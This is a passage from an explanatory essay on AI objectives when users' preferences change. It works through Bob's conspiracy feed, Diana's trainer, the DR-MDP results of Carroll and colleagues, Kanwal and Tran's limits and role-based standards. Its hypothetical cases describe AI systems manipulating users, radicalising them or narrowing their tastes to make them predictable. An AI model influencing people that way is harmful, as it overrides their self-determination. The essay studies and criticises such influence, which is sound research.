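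But the theatre lover can expect to gain only if the chance of a centre for theatre is at least 60%, and the climber only if it is at most 40%, so no single estimate makes the move worthwhile for both. The assistant could require all the selves to use the same beliefs, which is easy for beliefs about towns but not for Bob's theories about officials.

#### Why inaction usually wins

Under this rule, any self can block an action but not inaction, however bad that self thinks inaction is. Influenced Bob rates three steps of inaction at −300, and the AI still does nothing. Carroll and colleagues work through five examples for all the objectives, and in every one except Charlie's, this rule leaves the AI with its default action.

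The baseline determines what gets this protection. Suppose a platform already shows Bob conspiracy theories at every step and its designers take that as the status quo. Influenced Bob rates three exposures at 300 and would lose from any change, so he blocks every change that natural Bob would prefer. The AI now has to expose Bob every time, even though the ratings and the rule are the same. Carroll and colleagues define the status quo as the system not existing, which rules out this baseline. But as in the search engine and tutor examples, designers may have to decide what would have existed in the system's place.

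The best defence of the rule is that it is a procedural precaution and doesn't rank natural Bob above influenced Bob. Such caution seems right for a feed whose designers don't know how it affects people. It is much less convincing when the rule forbids a gambling app to remind a man of his losses because one of his possible selves would rather not know. To accept the rule there, a designer has to believe that wrongly interfering is worse than wrongly standing by, and people's preferences don't establish that. Carroll and colleagues don't claim that they do. They say that if no action a system could take is acceptable to every self, its designers should perhaps ask whether to build it at all.

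### What eight counterexamples prove

Carroll and colleagues write that their comparison suggests "a straightforward solution to the problems of changing preferences may not exist", and they describe their examples as proofs that each objective they consider fails somewhere. Their only general theorem about incentives for influence concerns real-time ratings in cases with two preference states. They do not claim that an objective must rest on a value judgement to resist bad influence.

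Eight is also a small number, since there are endless ways to combine several sets of ratings. Three more come from theories of fairness and of choice under uncertainty. One maximises the sum of the selves' totals. Another, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, maximises the lowest total. A third minimises the largest *regret*, meaning the amount by which a self's total falls short of the best it could have had. Bob's ratings over three steps give these results:

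| Exposures | Natural Bob's total | Influenced Bob's total | Sum | Lower total | Larger regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | −300 | −270 | −300 | 600 |
| 1 | −80 | −100 | −180 | −100 | 400 |
| 2 | −190 | 100 | −90 | −190 | 220 |
| 3 | −300 | 300 | 0 | −300 | 330 |

Maximising the lowest total favours one exposure, minimising the largest regret favours two, and maximising the sum favours three. Unambiguous desirability allows none. Each possible number of exposures is therefore right under some respectable rule. Carroll and colleagues left the first three rules out of their comparison. They were confident that minimising regret would run into trouble, because it compares the regrets of different selves, and their preliminary look at the other two kinds of rule didn't suggest that they would handle influence any better.

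Designers can also combine the eight objectives. For example, an AI could maximise real-time ratings but be barred from any action that the person's initial self would rate below inaction. This protects natural Bob, who would reject the exposure, and Derek and Charlie, whose real-time ratings are best if the AI leaves them alone. But if Bob arrives already influenced, he approves of exposure at the start and at every later step, so the AI keeps him in a state that he would otherwise leave after one step.

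Another option, which Kanwal and Tran propose, is to allow a limited amount of influence. Suppose the designer adds their limit on total influence to real-time ratings, and counts each step that Bob spends influenced as one unit. With a limit of one unit in a three-step session, the feed scores highest by leaving him alone. With a limit of two, it can expose him every time and score 100 instead of 30. The outcome depends on the limit, which Bob's ratings don't determine.

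These extra candidates fail too, but someone might still find another formula that handles every case acceptably.

Saying that an objective "fails" is also a value judgement. Carroll and colleagues label each objective's result in each example as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess, and they call this a normative judgement to which readers may object. Someone who thinks Derek's ambition should prevail won't count his case against initial ratings, and would need a different example to reject them, such as the one in which Bob starts out influenced. Nearly everyone would share some of these verdicts, but an argument that uses them can't show from facts about preferences alone that an objective is bad.

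An engineer can also object that failing in one example doesn't make an objective useless. Unambiguous desirability may suit a system whose users mostly agree with their other possible selves. Carroll and colleagues are mainly worried about open-ended assistants and feeds, which have to handle so many kinds of cases that designers can't write a new formula for each. The objection is a good one for a narrow product, but the engineer still has to know which cases will come up and which results would be acceptable in them.

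### What a general proof would need

A proof that covered every objective would first need to define "objective". The definition might include any rule that takes the set of reachable selves, their ratings and the effects of each action, and returns a policy. The proof would then state conditions that a good rule should meet, and show that no rule can meet them all.

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem, the model for this kind of proof, shows that with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into one can always satisfy a short list of reasonable-sounding conditions. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) takes a step toward such a proof for AI, though it studies groups of people, not one person's successive selves. It treats a whole AI system as a *social choice function*, a rule that turns many people's preferences into an outcome, and examines which conditions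 the system meets. One condition is Pareto efficiency, applied to people instead of selves. Another is that people should not get a worse outcome because they stated their preferences. The paper notes that an AI may not meet this condition, since it may use what people tell it to pursue some other goal.

Similar conditions for one changing person are easy to suggest from the failures above:

- If every reachable self prefers one policy to another, the AI doesn't choose the other. Real-time ratings break this condition in the example where both selves would rather be left alone.
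- The AI doesn't keep a person in a state that she would soon leave without it. Initial ratings break this with the Bob who starts out influenced.
- A self that could come about only through manipulation can't block help that the person wants. Unambiguous desirability breaks this with the accurate articles.

The first condition is already precise. The second is fairly precise once the designer has a baseline, but it is too strong, since it would forbid a doctor from preventing a patient's relapse into despair. The third uses the word "manipulation", which the formal model doesn't define. A proof would need a definition, and that definition would include the disputed judgement as a premise.

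Even a successful proof would leave designers with a choice. After Arrow proved his theorem, people still chose voting methods, by deciding which of his conditions mattered least. They also found kinds of disagreement for which all his conditions can be met, such as when everyone ranks the options by their distance from a favourite point on a single left–right scale. A theorem about changing selves would probably have exceptions too, such as cases in which one policy is best for every self. Where it did apply, designers would have to give up one of the conditions and decide for themselves which one.

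Carroll and colleagues don't attempt a proof of this kind, but they do make an argument that applies to every formula. It starts from two situations that have the same model but seem to call for different treatment.

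## Testing whether the formal model can settle the choice

Diana is tired, and her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. A nudge leaves her energised, and without one she stays tired or becomes tired again. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she is energised, she does, and she also wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired, although she knows she won't want it then.

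Carroll and colleagues gave this example the same numbers as Bob's. Tired Diana rates inaction at 10 and a nudge at −100, and energised Diana rates them at −100 and 100. The two models differ only in their labels, with "tired", "energised" and "nudge" in place of Bob's "natural", "influenced" and "expose". Yet many people would leave Bob alone and get Diana off the couch, perhaps because the energised Diana seems closer to the person she would like to be.

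### The argument in three premises

1. Bob's case and Diana's case have the same model, with the same states, ratings and transitions.
2. The designer's rule for choosing a policy depends only on the model, so it treats two cases with the same model alike.
3. The AI ought to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana.

Any rule therefore goes wrong in at least one of the two cases. Real-time ratings would have the AI expose Bob and nudge Diana. Unambiguous desirability would have it do nothing for either. Minimising the largest regret over three steps would have it expose Bob twice and nudge Diana twice. The counterexamples to the eight objectives count against one formula at a time, but this argument also covers formulas that nobody has written yet.

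Carroll and colleagues cautiously conclude that the model's mathematical structure may not be enough to identify the correct way of behaving in an ambiguous case, even if exactly one way is correct. They call this *unidentifiability*, a term statisticians use when the available data can't determine a quantity.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate their claim with a combined model in which a session starts at random as either Bob's or Diana's, and say that any U(ξ) will misbehave in one of the two. This is too strong. U(ξ) scores a full record of events, so if the record shows which user is present, a designer can write a formula that uses natural Bob's ratings for Bob and energised Diana's ratings for Diana. They acknowledge that such ad hoc formulas are easy to write for simple examples. Their claim does hold for formulas that ignore which user is present. A designer who uses that information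 has settled the two cases by hand, and with a general-purpose assistant she would have to do the same for every other case.

### Giving Bob and Diana the same treatment

A critic can reject premise 3 and say that the trainer should leave Diana on the couch, because a person's refusal settles the matter at the time she makes it. Carroll and colleagues themselves warn that nudging her against her wishes may be paternalistic. When they grade what each of their eight objectives would do, they mark inaction as desirable for Bob and roughly desirable for Diana, and nudging her as hard to assess. By those grades, a rule that leaves both people alone does acceptably in both cases. Natural shifts, constrained real-time ratings and unambiguous desirability are all such rules. In the argument itself, they adopt the opposite verdict on Diana only "for the sake of argument". Premise 3 is therefore an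 assumption, and readers have to decide whether they share it.

In Diana's model, the obvious reason to nudge her, that she will be grateful, also supports doing nothing. If the trainer nudges her, she will be energised and glad that it did, but if it does nothing, she will still be tired and glad that it left her in peace. Harman (2009) names this pattern of justification in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*. Someone who favours the nudge needs a reason to give energised Diana's gratitude more authority than tired Diana's relief.

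Rejecting the verdict on Diana doesn't defeat the argument, because any other pair of cases with the same model and opposite verdicts would support it equally well. Suppose a man with depression has an assistant that can remind him to take his medicine. He is well when it reminds him and ill when it doesn't. While ill, he wants no reminders, even for times when he is well, and while well, he always wants them, even for times when he is ill. With suitable numbers, this case has the same model as Bob's, and it seems harder to say that the assistant should not remind him.

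The critic can defend her position by pointing out that doctors let competent patients refuse treatment. But she is then judging that a present refusal outranks later approval, and the man disagrees with her whenever he is well. Applied consistently, her rule also lets a feed keep showing conspiracy theories to Bob if he arrives already influenced and asks for them.

One could also treat the two alike by influencing both. Defenders of real-time ratings might say that, if the numbers are right, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is the best policy. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes ratings from different selves are comparable and a life's value is the sum of its moments, and both assumptions are disputed. Many people would rather have a life that gets better than one that gets worse, even if the moments added up to the same total.

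### Whether the ratings would really match

Premise 1 may look like the weakest, because being nagged to exercise is a small annoyance while becoming a conspiracy theorist is a disaster. Tired Diana might rate a nudge at only −1, and natural Bob might rate exposure at −1000.

With those numbers, a single formula can get both cases right. By real-time ratings over ten steps, inaction is worth 100 to both Diana and Bob. Constant nudging is worth −1 + 9 × 100 = 899 to Diana, and constant exposure is worth −1000 + 900 = −100 to Bob, so the AI nudges Diana and leaves Bob alone. This result depends on the length of the session, because from 13 steps onwards exposure scores higher than inaction for Bob too.

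The formula also depends on comparing one self's numbers with another's. If ratings show only how a given self compares the options, the zero and unit of each scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. We can then multiply all of tired Diana's new ratings by 10 and subtract 90 without changing her preferences. Her 10 for inaction stays at 10 and her −1 for a nudge becomes −100, as in the original table. Because each self here rates only two actions, a conversion like this exists between any two pairs of ratings that put the actions in the same order. So if different selves' ratings aren't comparable, premise 1 requires only that tired Diana and natural Bob both prefer inaction and that energised Diana and influenced Bob both prefer the alternative, which is true in the two stories.

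Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that, without comparability, two such cases could have the same numbers even if engineers could recover the true ratings for each state of mind. The techniques used in practice make a match even more likely. If an app collects only thumbs up and thumbs down, a man appalled by a conspiracy video and a woman annoyed by her trainer both press thumbs down.

Differences in how people change are harder to dismiss. Diana's energy fades by the evening, whereas belief in a conspiracy may last for years. A rule that allowed only influence that wears off quickly would permit nudging Diana but not Bob. But it would also forbid a nudge that started a lifelong habit of exercise, and allow propaganda every night if its effect wore off by morning. How long the influence lasts separates Bob from Diana, but it doesn't seem to be the reason for treating them differently.

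The designer also cannot keep tiredness out of θ the way she could keep hunger out, because tired Diana and energised Diana each reject the other's rule.

### Adding the missing facts

The models may match only because they leave out whatever makes the cases different. If so, the designer in premise 2 hasn't finished her work and needs a fuller model.

Beliefs are an obvious addition to the model. Kanwal and Tran use separate variables for the state of the world, what the person believes about it and what she prefers. In a model like theirs, exposure would move Bob's beliefs away from the facts, while a nudge need not change Diana's beliefs.

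People's wishes about how they change are another candidate. In the original model, each R_θ rates what the AI does and what happens in the world, but not the move from one preference state to another. Carroll and colleagues concede that the model can therefore express wishes about influence only implicitly, and they suggest letting people rate the move itself. Suppose a more detailed survey splits each −100 in two:

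| Who is rating what | The AI's action | Becoming the other self | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana on a nudge | −120 | 20 | −100 |
| Natural Bob on exposure | −20 | −80 | −100 |

Diana hates being nudged but would like to be energised, while Bob mainly fears what he would become. Under a rule that allows influence whenever people welcome the self it would produce, the AI now nudges Diana and leaves Bob alone.

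Kanwal and Tran propose something more elaborate. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. A quantity D_coh measures how far the layers recommend different actions at each step, and a policy is acceptable only if

Σₜ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε

Here sₜ combines the state of the world with the person's beliefs, γ is a number up to 1 that can make later conflicts count for less, and ε is the amount of conflict the designer tolerates. If Diana values her health, her wish to stay on the couch conflicts with it, and the conflict disappears once she is energised. Bob may have no such conflict in either state. The measure therefore supports the trainer nudging Diana but not the feed exposing Bob.

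But the trainer could also end Diana's conflict by persuading her that health doesn't matter much, as Alice's assistant did by soothing her worries. Kanwal and Tran would rather adjust the lower layer. Their example is someone who works to support a family until the job's demands undermine that commitment, and they suggest revising the goal of earning more so that it serves the commitment again. Most people would agree, but D_coh falls just as much if the person gives up the commitment instead.

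Carroll and colleagues anticipate the demand for a fuller model and accept that their result "partially relies on the incompleteness of the specification". They reply that designers will find it very hard to include everything relevant and to elicit it from people, and that engineers can't count on recovering the correct ratings. They therefore expect cases with matching models but opposite verdicts to keep occurring in practice.

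This is a reasonable prediction about engineering, but it doesn't prove that the task is impossible. How hard the task is depends on the system. A feed that records only clicks can't learn what Diana thinks of becoming someone who exercises, but a chatbot can ask her.

Even if the prediction were right, the argument could show only that a sparse model is inadequate. Most philosophers accept that two situations can call for different treatment only if they differ in some factual respect. So if Bob and Diana deserve different treatment, some fact about them explains why, and once that fact is included, their models no longer match. The argument therefore doesn't work against a complete model.

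### Whether choosing the facts is a value judgement

Every modeller leaves things out. An engineer designing a bridge includes the wind and ignores the colour of the paint without making an ethical judgement. She has an independent test of relevance, which is whether a factor affects the bridge's chance of standing up.

Such a test is harder to find for Bob and Diana, because almost any fact that differs between them would separate their models. If Bob uses his feed at night and Diana's trainer contacts her in the afternoon, adding the time of day would separate the models as effectively as adding deception does, and it might help to predict how they respond. A designer would choose deception because she thinks it affects whether influence is acceptable, so she would be relying on a view about acceptable influence before writing any formula.

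An engineer could answer that she will record everything and let each person say what is relevant. This sometimes works. For example, natural Bob cares whether the theories are true, and so does influenced Bob, who believes them. If all of a person's selves agree that a fact matters, adding it to the model is ordinary modelling that designers with different ideals could both do.

Agreeing that a fact matters doesn't settle how it should count. Both Dianas might accept that her tiredness is relevant, but tired Diana sees it as a reason to let her rest, while energised Diana sees it as a reason to ignore her refusal. Carroll and colleagues similarly say that a designer who models beliefs separately still has to take a normative stance on how the objective treats them.

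The survey that split each −100 measures what people want, but it leaves the designer a similar decision about when wanting the result is enough to justify the action. The rule that got Diana off the couch lets her view of the result override her view of the action. Simply adding the two numbers would leave her where she is. A woman might love to speak French but have told her assistant to stop interrupting her work with French phrases. Like Diana, she welcomes the result and refuses the means. Under the rule that nudges Diana, the assistant would keep interrupting her.

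Facts about what causes preferences to change again raise the question of whether value judgements are needed. *Moral Change or Noise?* points to methods for people who are still learning what they want, which model that learning and aim at their "eventual well-formed preferences". Psychologists may be able to show that Diana is learning that she enjoys exercise. But whether her eventual preference, or Bob's, is well formed depends partly on what a designer means by "well formed".

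### Rewriting any objective as a fixed reward

It is tempting to blame the trouble on having several reward functions and to go back to an ordinary MDP. Carroll and colleagues prove that designers can always do so. For any objective U(ξ) in a DR-MDP, there is an MDP with exactly the same optimal policies. They build it in three steps:

1. Replace each state with the whole history up to that point, (s₀, θ₀, a₀, …, sₜ, θₜ).
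2. Keep the original probabilities, and let each transition add the latest action and its results to the history.
3. Give a reward of 0 at every step except the last, where the reward is U(ξ) for the completed history.

Every course of events then earns the same total in both models, so the same policies come out best.

Suppose Diana starts out tired and the trainer has two chances to nudge her. There are four possible histories. The table gives the reward at the end under two objectives, one using her initial self's ratings and the other using her final self's.

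| What the trainer does | Reward by initial ratings | Reward by final ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, then nothing | 20 | 20 |
| Nothing, then a nudge | −90 | 0 |
| A nudge, then nothing | −90 | −90 |
| A nudge, then a nudge | −200 | 200 |

Each column gives an ordinary MDP with one fixed reward function. An AI that maximises the middle column leaves Diana alone, and one that maximises the right-hand column nudges her both times. The theorem applies to both, and it would also apply to an objective that rewarded the trainer for making Diana miserable. Having a fixed-reward version is therefore no evidence in an objective's favour.

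Once someone has chosen, the theorem lets engineers apply the standard methods for MDPs, and the choice is in one place where others can inspect it. But the set of states becomes much larger. With two actions and 30 steps, there are more than a billion histories.

Many objectives need much less memory than that. Real-time ratings require only the current θ and the state of the world. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) discusses *reward machines*, which track only the part of the past that affects the reward. One example gives a reward of 1 for dessert only if it comes after the main course. The paper notes that DR-MDPs resemble these machines. A machine for Diana's trainer could record whether she had asked for nudges before she became tired, and reward nudges only if she had. This would express compactly the rule that earlier requests bind, but someone would still have to decide that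 they should.

The theorem covers only objectives that score one course of events at a time. It doesn't apply to unambiguous desirability, which compares averages that depend on everything that might have happened. A record of what did happen doesn't contain those averages. For example, we can't tell from one piano pupil's history how many others would come to detest the piano. The argument about Bob and Diana is broader than the theorem because it applies to any rule that depends only on the model.

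The theorem also implies that if some U(ξ) is correct for Diana, a single reward function over histories captures it. But a designer can't find this "true reward function" without first knowing which column of the table, if either, is correct.

### Putting preferences into the state

A simpler proposal treats θ as one more feature of the world, like the weather. The state becomes the pair (s, θ), and a single reward function R(s, θ, a, s′, θ′) covers every case. Here s′ and θ′ describe the world and the person after the action.

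When a nudge turns tired Diana into energised Diana, the function needs one number for that step. Tired Diana would give −100 and energised Diana 100. Carroll and colleagues distinguish two ways to read the proposal. If the rating always comes from the self at the start of the step, the designer enters −100. She has then adopted real-time ratings, with their faults, and has ignored θ′ without giving a reason. If the proposal doesn't specify whose rating to enter, it leaves the original question unanswered. Entering 0, the average of the two, would be another answer and would need its own defence.

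The first reading also loses information that a DR-MDP keeps. Suppose that on Sunday, while energised, Diana asks the trainer to nudge her on Monday whatever she says then. She is rating Monday's step as a self who won't be there on Monday. A DR-MDP can include this rating, but the single function can't, because its reward for Monday depends only on how Diana is on Monday. Carroll and colleagues think such ratings can be very important, for example when someone who isn't being manipulated is dismayed at the prospect of being manipulated and happy.

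The designer can restore the information by adding Sunday's request to the state, but must then decide whether the request still counts when Diana refuses on Monday. Changing the notation doesn't distinguish Bob's case from Diana's either, because if θ is added to the state in both models, the enlarged models also match.

### What holds with and without the moral verdicts

If we grant that the AI should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, then in a model as sparse as theirs, no rule based only on states, ratings and transitions gives the right result in every case. This is a strong result about general-purpose systems, but a company that sells only fitness trainers can favour the energised customer, tell people so before they sign up, and avoid cases like Bob's.

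The result also does not establish that every possible specification is inadequate. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which cites the work on influenceable rewards, concludes that alignment is "fundamentally underspecified" because human intentions are contested, conflict with each other and change. It accepts that people can still build useful systems, but argues that they must keep making normative choices to manage competing objectives. The pair of cases supports the paper's conclusion only for sparse models. For richer models, the conclusion has to rest on the observation that people can agree on the facts, and that those facts matter, but still weigh them differently.

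Suppose we don't grant the verdicts. One designer would respect the present refusal in both cases, and her colleague would influence both people because their later ratings are high. Each has a rule that depends only on the model and always gives the answer she thinks is right, so the unidentifiability argument doesn't count against either. But the two rules give opposite instructions for the same states, ratings and transitions, and we can't tell from the model which designer is right. This weaker conclusion requires no view about Diana, though it does assume that the ratings don't already measure well-being on a common scale. If they did, and if well-being were all that mattered, the sum of the ratings would settle the choice.

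A further fact about the person, how she wants conflicts between her selves resolved, could still settle the disagreement. Suppose both Dianas agree that the Diana who signed up for the trainer on a rested Sunday morning should decide. The designer could then use Diana's rule instead of supplying one. People do make arrangements like this when they hire a trainer who won't take no for an answer. Bob's two selves are less likely to agree on who should decide. If influenced Bob thinks officials had been deceiving him all his life, he is unlikely to want his earlier self, whom he believes they deceived, to decide what he sees.

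## Setting rules for how influence may happen

Diana can settle the conflict between her selves by agreeing in advance that the rested one decides. Most people have no such arrangement with their assistants, and Bob's two selves would be unlikely to agree on one. A designer might therefore regulate how preferences change instead of deciding whose preferences should win. Voters who disagree about who should govern can still agree that nobody may stuff the ballot boxes, and perhaps designers who disagree about how to live could agree on rules for how influence may happen.

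Four invented cases, each involving an AI system, help to test this idea:

- A *tutor* teaches algebra to a bored pupil. She ends up loving it, which would never have happened otherwise.
- A *therapist* treats a gambler who asked for help. On some evenings he wants to give up the treatment. After a year he no longer wants to bet.
- A *feed* turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he is happy with the result.
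- An *advocate* argues for vegetarianism. It tells no lies, hides no relevant facts and uses only valid arguments, and eight in ten of its listeners give up meat.

Most people would probably approve of the tutor and the therapist, object to the feed, and disagree about the advocate.

### Pursuing well-being within five limits

The most detailed set of rules comes from Kanwal and Tran. They want an AI to pursue a person's well-being, but only by policies that respect certain limits on how it may change her. R*(τ) stands for her true well-being over a whole course of events τ. Nobody can observe it, so the AI works with an estimate, R̂*, that it forms from her behaviour, feedback and language. The limits, which Kanwal and Tran call "meta-preferences", don't tell the AI what to pursue. They rule out some ways of pursuing it:

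1. Inner coherence: the limit on conflict between layers of preference that came up in Diana's case, with its tolerance written here as ε_coh.
2. Reflective endorsement: D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl. In her preference state at the end, θ_T, she must not regret the course of events too much. D_refl is high if she would then prefer a readily available alternative.
3. Bounded influence: Σₜ Δ(t; π, π₀) ≤ B, and Δ(t; π, π₀) ≤ δ_max at every step. These are the two caps on distance from the baseline mentioned earlier.
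4. Epistemic integrity: E[error(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ error(bₜ) for every belief *b* that feeds into her preferences. Her factual mistakes must not be likely to grow.
5. Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the AI is of what she wants, the more it should protect her ability to shape her own future. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for this one.

Reflective endorsement does little to protect Bob. If the feed exposes him at all three steps, he ends up as a conspiracy theorist who wouldn't change anything, so the feed passes. If it exposes him twice and then stops, he ends up in his natural state and rates the session at −190, when he could have had 30 by being left alone, so the feed fails. Despite its name, the formula doesn't require any reflection, since it uses whatever preferences he has at the end. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on when the person looks back, and suggest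 that designers could count her regret over a longer period instead.

Bounded influence restrains the feed, but it adds up the distance from the baseline at every step, so it penalises changes that last. Suppose a course runs for 40 weeks and the tutor raises the pupil's liking for algebra five points above the baseline. If this happens in week 5 and lasts, it uses up 36 × 5 = 180 points of the budget B. If it happens in week 36, it uses up 5 × 5 = 25. With a budget of 100, the tutor breaks the limit by succeeding early. Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula caps how far the pupil is from the baseline at any moment, however slowly she got there.

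The distance measure also affects which feeds a limit blocks. One feed might raise someone's interest in a single topic by six points, while another raises her interest in four topics by three points each. The straight-line distance, as on a map, is 6 for both feeds, because √(4 × 3²) = 6. If the designer adds up the separate changes instead, the distances are 6 and 12, and a limit of 10 blocks only the second feed. Kanwal and Tran say that the right measure follows from how engineers represent preferences. That settles part of the question, but not whether a point of change in someone's religion counts the same as a point of change in her taste in music.

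The formula can also miss influence from the product's design. Kanwal and Tran distinguish the AI's actions from the "interaction structure", the way people design a product to present information and options. If π and π₀ both run inside an app that plays the next video automatically, autoplay affects the person equally under both policies, so its influence cancels out.

Epistemic integrity covers factual errors, not moral disagreement. Kanwal and Tran have reason to care about such errors, since they found that students' preferences about education rested partly on inaccurate folk theories and changed once the students' beliefs were corrected. They explain that a system should at least not make errors worse, but their formula requires that errors not grow, whatever the cause. Suppose the gambler's friends persuade him that a slot machine is "due" to pay out. The AI hasn't misled him, yet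 it breaks the limit unless it talks him out of the idea. A duty to correct other people's falsehoods suits a therapist better than a search engine, so the designer has to decide whether the system must correct errors it didn't cause or only avoid making errors worse.

Kanwal and Tran point to a common measure of empowerment, the *mutual information* between a person's actions and what happens next, which is roughly how much her choices determine her future. If she can bring about any of four futures and is equally likely to choose each, the measure is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the same thing happens whatever she does, it is 0. By this measure, a choice of eight beers is more empowering (3 bits) than a choice of four careers (2 bits). To avoid this result, the designer has to say which differences between futures matter.

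Kanwal and Tran leave many such details open on purpose. The table separates what research could settle from what it couldn't.

| Free parameter | What facts can settle | What needs a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of well-being, R̂* | What people enjoy and say they want | What else well-being includes, and how much each part counts |
| Reference policy, π₀ | How preferences would develop under each candidate | Which candidate is the fair comparison |
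| Distance measures, d, D_coh and D_refl | Which representation of preferences best predicts choices | How serious one kind of change, conflict or regret is compared with another |
| Tolerances, ε_coh, ε_refl, B and δ_max | Which actions each setting would block | How much conflict, regret or influence is too much |
| Measure of error | How far a belief is from a known frequency | What counts as good evidence on contested claims |
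| End point, T, and discount, γ | How long effects last | When a person's verdict counts, and how much later conflict matters |

Every row has an entry in the right-hand column, as Kanwal and Tran would expect. They write that each choice "reflects empirical assumptions and normative commitments", and that their five limits are not uniquely correct. They aim to make these commitments explicit, and the formulas achieve this, since two designers who disagree can at least find the parameter they disagree about.

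### Being able to stop or turn back

All the formulas above measure results, such as conflict, distance or error. Another approach is to examine what part the person played in the change. In *1. Premise one*, the first in a series of essays, Ammann (2023) argues that people's values really change, and in later essays considers which changes are *legitimate*.

Three people come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Finley's recommender system keeps showing Finley jazz videos until Finley is obsessed. All three end up with the same taste, so a view about the worth of jazz can't explain why Elsa's case is disturbing and Daniel's isn't. According to Ammann, the difference is that Daniel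 directed the process himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point, while the cult undermined Elsa's ability to do so. Finley's case falls in between.

Ammann is harsher about recommender systems in general in *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*. A platform that can influence its users can predict them more accurately by making them more predictable. An assistant that chooses someone's dinner might predict her choices better by narrowing her tastes, without her active involvement, until she always wants a burger and fries. A commenter replies that most recommenders are myopic, and that clickbait may even make people less predictable. The commenter thinks the deeper difficulty would remain even if every company were benevolent, because nobody has managed to specify which changes are legitimate.

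According to *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop abstract, AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes to people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A therapy chatbot that keeps a user in his old patterns of thought would therefore break this rule, though it might not break a rule that only limits influence.

Ammann also has a good argument that people with very different values, such as a devout person and an atheist, could accept this condition. If we didn't know what place in society we would occupy, we would want everyone to be free to develop their own values. And because people have so often been wrong about what matters, we each have a reason to stay able to change our minds.

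Still, some people want to give up the ability to turn back. A monk who takes lifelong vows may think his life is better because he can't easily leave it. A reader of Ammann's essay made a similar point with the example of a hanging bridge that is dangerous to stop on halfway. Someone might sensibly agree to a change that she can't interrupt, and the gambler may want his therapist to continue on the evenings when he asks it to stop. Ammann finds the objection somewhat persuasive but worries that giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes.

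That caution has a drawback, which Ammann accepts. If a button could magically make everyone in the world peaceful, the account would rule out pressing it unless some elaborate process behind the button preserved everyone's self-determination. Someone who would press it thinks that peace matters more than how people came to want it. The account therefore doesn't rank peacefulness against aggression, but it ranks self-determination above peace, and a person's existing preferences don't establish that ranking.

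It is also unclear how much an ability to turn back matters when the influence removes the wish to use it. Bob can close his feed whenever he likes, but once he believes the theories, he has no reason to.

### Giving both sides an equal chance

Ammann's condition concerns the person alone, but influence between a person and an AI could also be unfair because only one of them ever changes. *On The Formal Definition of Alignment*, a forum post, proposes that a superintelligent AI should give people accurate data and valid inferences and let them choose their own values. When the AI and a person discuss values, both should be about equally likely to change their minds.

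This rule seems to condemn teaching, since pupils learn far more from teachers than teachers do from pupils. The post's allowance for accurate data and valid inferences covers the algebra itself. But the tutor also leaves the pupil loving algebra, and a good teacher may leave her caring about fairness and honesty. The pupil has little chance of changing the tutor's values in return, so the rule counts against much of what parents hope a teacher will do.

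The rule of equal chances also applies regardless of who is right. In an 1850 debate between an abolitionist and a slave owner, it would have required the abolitionist to be as likely to give way as his opponent.

A company could also satisfy the rule in unhelpful ways. A chatbot that gave up its position half the time, whatever the user said, would appear balanced if the user did the same. And fairness within each conversation doesn't guarantee fairness across all of them. Suppose an assistant discusses politics with a million people, changes the minds of a tenth of them, and is persuaded in a tenth of the conversations. Its users push it in many directions, so their effects largely cancel out, while 100,000 people have moved towards the views of one system.

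The proposal does identify a danger that rules about honesty miss. The vegetarian advocate passes any test of truthfulness, yet only the listeners change their views.

As an exception, the post allows that strategic manipulation might be justified if someone's values are extremely dangerous, though it classes this as a deliberate use of misalignment. Someone then has to decide which values are that dangerous, and so has to rank preferences after all. A commenter suggests that the proposal amounts to coherent extrapolated volition. The reply is that extrapolated volition lets an AI act on its prediction of what people would want, even against their present wishes, which the proposal forbids. The commenter answers that the exception removes this difference, because AI advisers would look ahead and stop people from using their freedom to endanger others' freedom.

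### Duties that come with a role

We don't expect teachers to be as open to persuasion as their pupils, because we know what a teacher's role is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues base a general proposal on this kind of knowledge about roles. They accept that an AI can sometimes aim at what a person would prefer if she were better informed. But when her values change through drift, choice or a transforming experience, the new values are no better informed than the old ones, so more information won't help the AI choose between them. They conclude that an AI should follow the standards that suit its social role. A narrow system would follow the standards for its task, and a general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant.

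Their good assistant doesn't presume to know exactly what someone wants. It might put her lasting values ahead of her immediate request. It lets those values grow and change without manipulating or restricting them, and it may refuse to help her harm others. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision and takes no position on which option is best. This would improve on the unanimity rule in Taylor's case, which let the AI break the tie between cooking and teaching arbitrarily.

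Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already work this way, though they don't describe it so. In RLHF, the people who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which they would enjoy as users. Training on those judgements teaches the chatbot an approximation of a standard.

Roles give clear guidance where people have had centuries to work out what a role requires. A tutor may change a pupil's interests but shouldn't recruit her to a political party. It is less clear which role a feed should play. A newspaper editor would leave the conspiracy theories out, a librarian would shelve them where Bob could find them if he looked, and a postman would deliver whatever Bob had ordered. The role chosen for the feed therefore largely decides whether and how Bob comes across the theories.

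Established roles can also contain bad standards. In the middle of the twentieth century, many doctors thought that a good doctor hid cancer diagnoses from patients, and an AI doctor built to that ideal would have lied to them. The ideal of a good assistant is also incomplete. It permits "normatively acceptable" ways of changing and forbids manipulation, but someone has to decide which ways are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to avoid that judgement. They want the people affected by a system to negotiate and agree on its standards, which changes who makes the judgement and may well produce a better one.

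### The four cases under each rule

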